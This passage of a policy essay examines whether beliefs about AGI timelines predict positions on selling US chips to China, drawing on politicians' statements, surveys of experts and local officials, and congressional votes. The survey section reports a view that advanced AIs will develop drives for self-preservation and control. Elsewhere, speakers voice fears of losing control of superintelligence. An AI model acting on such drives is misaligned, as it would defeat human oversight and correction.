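A ban on sales is harder to justify this way. If Washington refuses to sell China chips, Chinese companies buy more from Huawei, and American tags can't track Huawei's chips. A treaty supporter might therefore prefer selling tagged chips to a ban. But Washington couldn't force China to keep the tags working, and if negotiations failed, China would still have the chips. Which policy is better for a treaty depends on how many chips Huawei can make and how likely Beijing is to sign.

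Astral Codex Ten gives another reason to deny the chips. People who take superintelligence seriously are especially reluctant to let a dictatorship have it. On this view, safety rules and chip controls fit together well because the rules would shrink the American lead so little. The essay estimates that the safety bills then under discussion would add 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model, reducing a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold, while large chip sales would shrink the lead far more.

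The essay calls it odd that David Sacks opposes safety rules because of the race yet supports chip sales to China. Sacks could reply that he measures the race by market share, not compute, and that rules slowing American companies might reduce their share more than chip sales do. But he would still have to explain why better-equipped Chinese competitors wouldn't take some of that share.

#### Two races

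Mark Beall, who helped launch the Pentagon's AI centre and now works for the AI Policy Network, told the June 2025 hearing that the United States was in two races. The first is against China for commercial, military and political advantage. The second is the race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of the result.

Beall wanted to win the first race under both definitions of winning. He called it critical to stop chip smuggling to China, citing an estimate that smugglers had moved 100,000 advanced chips there in a year. He also wanted to supply American AI to friendly countries before they had to choose an alternative. For the second race, he proposed a "narrow dialogue" with Beijing if very powerful and uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. The two governments might agree to limit superintelligence if each could verify that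 the other was complying.

His timeline affects when he would start talking to China, but not whether he would sell it chips. The weakness in his plan is that the same chips matter in both races, so Beijing may see a proposal to limit superintelligence as another attempt to win the first race.

Mowshowitz also rejects the usual aim of the race, and disagrees with anyone who puts beating China ahead of human survival. But in May 2025 he attacked the administration for abandoning the diffusion rule, and wrote that a government that prioritised winning should at least try to win.

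Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that trying to win was the opposite of what would encourage international cooperation. Another commenter replied that Mowshowitz was showing people who wanted to win but opposed the controls that their own goal called for them. Mowshowitz also supported the controls for his own reasons. Ngo's worry still applies, because officials may accept the advice on winning and ignore the warning that the race is dangerous.

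### Could selling chips delay AGI?

Ruthenis took Ngo's objection further. He thought American blunders in AI were good because they might delay AGI, and he preferred three more years to a small chance that American companies would build it safely. He thought selling chips to China might be one of these useful blunders, because China preferred to follow others, had little interest in racing to AGI, and would use the chips for other things.

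This argument works only while chips are scarce and each chip sold to China is one an American company doesn't get. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nvidia makes 10 million chips. American companies use half of theirs to develop better models, while Chinese companies use only a fifth. If all the chips stay in the United States, 5 million go towards better models. If 1 million go to China instead, the total falls to 4.7 million.

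A drop of 6% wouldn't delay AGI by close to three years. The drop would become an increase if Chinese companies used more than half of their chips to develop better models, which they might do if the extra compute made them think they could catch up. Ruthenis acknowledged a fairly solid objection, that it would be easier to ban AGI research if the West controlled the chips, but said he would still give up that advantage for a few more years.

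A person can also expect rapid progress without expecting AGI. Sacks already supported exports in May 2025, when he forecast a millionfold gain within about four years. He doubts that anyone can pull far ahead, so he does not expect even rapid progress to end the race and make exports a mistake.

### Populists who distrust both China and the companies

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* that by September 2026 Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, were both urging their parties to give AI more attention. Neither man trusts the large technology companies.

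In October 2025 Bannon signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. He also opposed Nvidia's chip sales to China that year. These positions are consistent if he thinks nobody should have superintelligence, since the ban would stop American companies from building it and blocking the sales would keep the necessary chips from China.

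Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced a bill in January 2025 to cut off trade in AI technology with China and to stop American companies from doing AI research there. The next month he and Elizabeth Warren urged Howard Lutnick to tighten export controls on chips. That September he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the Energy Department test advanced AI systems, partly for the risk that people could lose control of them. Hawley therefore wants to restrict China's access to American AI as well as the American companies that say they are protecting the country from China.

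Sanders called in December 2025 for a moratorium on new data centres. His main concerns are jobs and the power of the very rich. A moratorium by itself could increase chip exports, because American companies would have nowhere to install new chips and Nvidia would look for other buyers. Slowing AI worldwide would also require export limits. We can't infer from Sanders's call for a moratorium which limits he would choose for China, so he doesn't belong in any one cell of the table.

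JD Vance now sometimes sounds like this group. In September 2026 he said that companies creating "Frankenstein" should look inward and stop rather than come to the government for regulation.

Distrust of concentrated power explains these positions better than beliefs about when AGI will arrive. It also limits the populists' alliance with Anthropic. Bannon and Amodei both oppose selling chips to China, but Amodei wants American companies to use their lead to develop powerful AI more carefully, while Bannon doesn't want them to build superintelligence without public consent.

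### Ginn would sell the chips and restrict the machines

Ginn's views on AGI and chips fit the hypothesis. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, he told TBPN that the idea of AI as a "deus ex machina" was dead. He thought the people he called zealots believed America had to build the first AI god before China did. Without that belief, he said, "none of their policies kinda make any sense". He thought they talked about China instead because they couldn't win support in Washington by saying what they believed.

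This is wrong as a general claim, though it may be a fair guess about some people. Mahnken's and Moolenaar's cases for controls both make sense without AGI, and Pottinger could give up his forecast and still list the same military uses.

Ginn compared chips to airliners. Boeing sells jets to China, but the United States holds back some advanced avionics and engine designs. He would likewise let Nvidia sell weakened chips such as the H20 but restrict the lithography machines that China needs to make its own chips. He considered this practical because each machine is the size of a house and costs about $200 million.

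Three days later, on another episode of TBPN, Ginn said he hoped the sales would make China dependent on Nvidia's hardware and software, and therefore less likely to invade Taiwan. When a host asked whether the United States shouldn't want China to have less compute if China was preparing an invasion, he said that isolating China made war more likely. So Ginn's case depends more on a belief that trade prevents war than on his doubts about AGI, and someone who expected AGI in 2028 could share that belief.

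The hosts also objected that China was already trying to reduce its dependence. Ginn thought outsiders overestimated the power of the Communist Party's leaders over Chinese companies, which preferred Nvidia's chips. The companies did want the chips, but Beijing later refused to let most of the H200s in, which suggests that he underestimated the leaders' power.

Ginn has changed his views on chipmaking machines at least once. In May 2025, he argued in *The Case for Exporting American AI* that regulating other countries' access to these machines wouldn't work, because Huawei would soon be self-sufficient. By August he was happy to restrict access. In October he wrote in *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy*, published by RealClearMarkets, that Huawei would make 5 million 910C-class chips a year by 2026 and that its memory supplier had stockpiled older Japanese tools.

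These claims are hard to reconcile. If China already has the machines it needs, it's too late to rely on restricting them. If it doesn't, Huawei is a weaker competitor than Ginn says, and Washington has less reason to sell China chips in order to hold Huawei back. In his May article, Ginn also wrote that China had obtained billions of dollars' worth of American chips through loopholes, "thereby turbocharging its AI initiatives". The hawks predict a similar result if Nvidia sells the chips openly.

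The Wall Street Journal's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), a reply to another of his articles, called the controls a "speed bump" and said nobody had meant them to be a wall. It noted that DeepSeek's founder had named them as his company's biggest constraint. So China's progress doesn't show that the controls failed, since it might have been faster without them.

Ginn also has a commercial interest, because his company, Hydra Host, works with the kind of data centres that would install exported American chips. But most of its possible customers are outside China, so it stands to gain more from his plan to "flood the world" with American hardware than from sales to Alibaba.

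Ginn agrees with Pottinger about chipmaking machines. Pottinger told Congress that Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell lithography machines to China and service equipment in its factories in ways that American companies couldn't. He wanted Washington to press its allies to close that gap. Erich Grunewald estimates that new limits on machines wouldn't affect Chinese AI models until about 2030. That delay matters little to Ginn, who expects AI to develop like other software. Pottinger thinks the pivotal moment is now, so he wants to withhold the chips as well.

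## What do surveys and votes show about the link between timelines and policy?

Examples such as Ginn and Pottinger show that people combine beliefs about AGI and chips in several ways, but not how common each combination is. People who argue about AGI in public may not be typical of the officials who set chip policy. To measure the link, someone would have to ask many policymakers both when they expect AGI and whether they would sell chips to China.

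Nobody seems to have published such a survey of members of Congress, their staff or federal officials. Surveys of policymakers about AI are rare. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) identifies only one earlier survey, which asked 690 local officials about uses such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. The best evidence comes from studies that measure beliefs about AI without asking about chip exports, and from votes on chip bills by members of Congress who rarely say when they expect AGI.

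### Two views among AI experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine-learning conference, and got 111 replies. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Because only 10% replied, the sample may overrepresent people already interested in AI safety.

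Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their answers formed two clusters. In one, people saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. In the other, people saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and tended to think that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

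Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many people must hold a mixture of the two views.

Survey respondents also chose when people should build AGI: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Those who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the claim that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while those who thought it should never be built gave 1.8.

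In Field's survey, people with the tool view, who were the least worried about AGI, preferred earlier dates for its arrival. That does not show that they expect it soonest, since a person's preferred date can differ from their forecast. An engineer might want AGI tomorrow but expect it in 2060.

Responses to the survey statement closest to a forecast suggest the opposite. Safety researchers mostly rejected the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, averaging 1.86, compared with 3.18 for academics and 2.93 for industry respondents. But the statement combines a forecast with a judgement about when to start worrying, and the safety researchers' average comes from at most about ten people.

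None of the survey's nine statements mentions China or chips, so it can't show whether people with the agent view want to deny China chips. If beliefs about AI come in clusters, as the survey suggests, any correlation a study finds between AGI timelines and views on chip policy could be due to another belief in the cluster, such as how dangerous AI is.

Field also gave each respondent a short text chosen at random, such as an extract from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* or a news article that didn't mention AGI. Respondents' opinions barely changed after reading it. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each of the four texts, so the experiment could probably have detected only a large effect.

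### Party and policy among local officials

Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from US counties, municipalities and townships in 2022, and another 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. They asked what effects AI would have between 2025 and 2050 and which federal policies would help.

Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects from AI but wanted different policies. In the researchers' model, Republicans' average support for AI policies was 0.8 points lower than Democrats' on a scale from -2 to 2. The gap was about 0.5 points on subsidies for making semiconductors and AI hardware in the United States, the question closest to chip policy. The parties differed significantly on only two expected effects, physical health and quality of life, and by less than 0.4 points on each. They didn't differ significantly on whether AI would make a war between great powers more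 likely.

Expected effects therefore can't explain much of the gap between the parties, but people in the same party who expected worse effects might still have wanted stricter policies. Hatz and colleagues tested part of this idea and found no significant link between support for regulating AI and the benefits people expected from it. They didn't run the same test for expected harms, which seem more likely to affect support for regulation.

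Among the officials surveyed, support for regulating AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, although expectations about specific effects up to 2050 didn't change significantly. This might mean that officials can change their minds about policy without changing their forecasts. However, the share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%. Different people answered each year, so the survey can't show how any one official's views changed.

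The results apply only partly to federal chip policy. Local officials don't control exports, and Hatz and colleagues caution that federal policymakers may think differently. Of the officials surveyed, 57% thought their governments were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and about half didn't feel informed enough to make them. The survey didn't ask when AGI would arrive, and it included questions about taxes, subsidies and a universal basic income, on which the parties disagree for reasons that have little to do with AI.

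### How Congress voted on chips

When members of Congress have voted on chip bills separately, nearly all of them have supported restrictions.

| Vote | Yes | No | Party breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act, full House, January 2026 | 369 | 22 | Democrats 202–0, Republicans 167–22 |
| AI Overwatch Act, House Foreign Affairs Committee, January 2026 | 42 | 2 | Both no votes were Republican; another Republican voted "present" |
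| Chip Security Act, House Foreign Affairs Committee | 42 | 0 | Unanimous |
| Annual defence bill, full House, July 2026 | 216 | 212 | Largely along party lines |

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control cloud rentals of restricted chips. The party figures come from the House Republican Cloakroom's *Monday, January 12th, 2026* (2026), a summary of that day's votes. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) lists Rich McCormick, Andy Barr and Darrell Issa as the three Republicans who didn't support the AI Overwatch Act. The unanimous vote comes from *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of Bill Huizenga, who sponsored the bill.

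The sponsors made their case without relying on AGI. Mike Lawler argued that the Chinese Communist Party was using cloud services to get around the controls, according to Capitol Releases. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), Brian Mast called advanced chips "the cutting edge of warfare" and objected to selling them to companies that he said worked for China's military.

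The vote on remote access is decent evidence that people don't need to expect AGI soon to support chip controls. If half of the 391 members who voted didn't expect AGI soon, then even if all 22 no votes came from that half, about 89% of them would still have voted for the bill.

But these votes are weak evidence of how much timelines matter, partly because members could avoid the hardest question, which was whether China should get the H200 chips that Trump had decided to sell. The committee's version of the AI Overwatch Act banned sales of Blackwell chips for two years, but Trump was already keeping those out of China. For the H200, it gave Congress a chance to block exports, which a member could support in order to give Congress more power. Republicans could also vote for it without openly opposing the president, since Banks's office presented the Senate version as reinforcing Trump's policy,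 according to WBIW.

Some of the 22 opponents of the remote-access bill may have voted against it for reasons unrelated to chips. On the same day, 45 Republicans voted against a trade bill for Haiti and 43 against one for Africa. If most of the 22 also opposed those bills, their votes may reflect a general dislike of the procedure leaders used for all three, which limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority.

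Votes on the defence bill are even harder to interpret. The House passed it narrowly in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), a very different result from the votes on chips alone. If the chip bills become law as part of the final package, a member's vote will mostly reflect views on military spending and everything else in the package.

Many of the important decisions are made without a recorded vote, so a study of votes would miss the removal of the Gain AI Act from the 2025 defence bill and Tim Scott's decision to back the three current bills. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Scott had not previously signalled support for them.

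### What the public comments could show

The comments the White House collected for its AI Action Plan in March 2025 may be more useful than votes, since a single comment can contain both a forecast and a request about exports. In its comment, Anthropic predicted powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, as Sarma and colleagues note. OpenAI also treated AGI as near in its own comment, and both companies supported strict export controls at the time.

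However, none of the largest technology companies asked to sell China the best chips, so their comments can't show what separates supporters of sales from opponents. The wider set of comments might, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of the commenters' AGI timelines with their views on chip sales. Such a comparison would also have to handle comments that never mention AGI, because, as Pottinger's testimony shows, leaving it out doesn't mean the writer thinks it is far away.

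### Which beliefs or interests predict chip policy best?

Views of China probably explain the votes in Congress better than AGI timelines do, because the sponsors' arguments are mostly about China's military and ruling party. But Sacks and Krishnan also want the United States to beat China, and they favour chip exports, so knowing that someone sees China as a rival isn't enough to predict their position. It would help more to know what they think China would do with the chips, and whether they think it can soon make its own.

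Party strongly predicts local officials' views on AI regulation but only weakly predicts votes on chips. Every Democrat who voted on the remote-access bill supported it, as did 88% of the Republicans. According to Lawfare, the parties had long agreed to restrict chip sales, and the Trump administration broke that agreement when it embraced them. In January 2026, Congress and the White House disagreed more sharply than the two parties did. Most Republicans on the Foreign Affairs Committee voted for a bill that Sacks opposed.

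Political events can also matter more than any of these beliefs. In November 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a "developing consensus" for limiting chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). He said this just after Huang resigned over his relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspected of spying for China.

Companies' interests affect what they say about chips in public, as OpenAI's changes of position suggest, but a person's employer is a poor guide to what that person believes about AGI. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often disagree about timelines. People also choose employers partly because of what they themselves believe. If Anthropic's staff support chip denial more than Nvidia's do, that could be because of the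 companies' interests or because people who expect AGI soon prefer to work at Anthropic.

How fast people expect takeoff to be might predict their views on chip policy better than when they expect AGI, because the case for chip denial depends on a small lead growing into a large one. There is no good data on this. Sarma and colleagues treat takeoff as a separate disagreement from when AGI arrives and how fast it spreads, and note that someone can expect AGI soon and still expect gradual improvement afterwards.

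Researchers would also have to define takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures it by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, and calls it fast if it takes minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one. Even that would be extremely fast growth by historical standards, so an official who expects a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense might still want to deny China chips.

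### A survey that could separate them

Congress has 535 voting members, so a survey with Field's response rate would get about 54 replies, too few to separate several related beliefs. A better survey would promise anonymity and include congressional staff, officials who work on export controls, and analysts outside government.

The survey should give everyone the same definition of AGI and ask for probabilities by several dates, such as 2028, 2032 and 2040. It should also ask when respondents expect China to make enough good chips of its own. If support for denial is highest among people who expect AGI at a middle date, as in the earlier invented example, a simple correlation between support and expected date might be near zero even if timelines mattered a lot.

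Questions about chip policy should also specify which chips and how many. It would also help to ask about a policy that shouldn't depend on timelines, such as funding for American AI research, which Sarma and colleagues think should continue regardless of when AGI arrives. If people who expect AGI soon support both policies equally, they may just want the government to do more about AI.

A survey that doesn't measure views of China could make timelines look far more important than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 officials expect AGI soon and 100 don't, and that 80 of the first group and 40 of the second are China hawks. Suppose also that 90% of hawks and 30% of everyone else want to deny China chips, whatever their timelines. Then 78% of the first group and 54% of the second will support denial. The survey would find a gap of 24 percentage points between the groups, even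 though timelines have no effect on support in this example.

An experiment would address this problem more directly. Researchers could randomly assign half the respondents to assume that AGI will arrive in 2030 and the other half to assume 2045, then ask both groups whether they would allow a particular chip sale. Random assignment should make the groups similar in party, employer and views of China. Researchers also wouldn't need to persuade respondents that the date is right, which Field's results suggest is hard to do with a short text. They could vary the speed of takeoff in the same way and see which change affects the answers more.

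People may not behave as they say they would in a hypothetical case, so researchers should also track real opinions over time. The Forecasting Research Institute already runs a panel that tracks experts' views on AI's capabilities, adoption and impact, and it could add questions about exports and recruit more policymakers. GovInfo publishes how each member voted in the full House, and researchers could compare those votes with what members have said about AGI. Only 22 members opposed the remote-access bill, so researchers would learn more from a separate vote on whether to sell China the H200.
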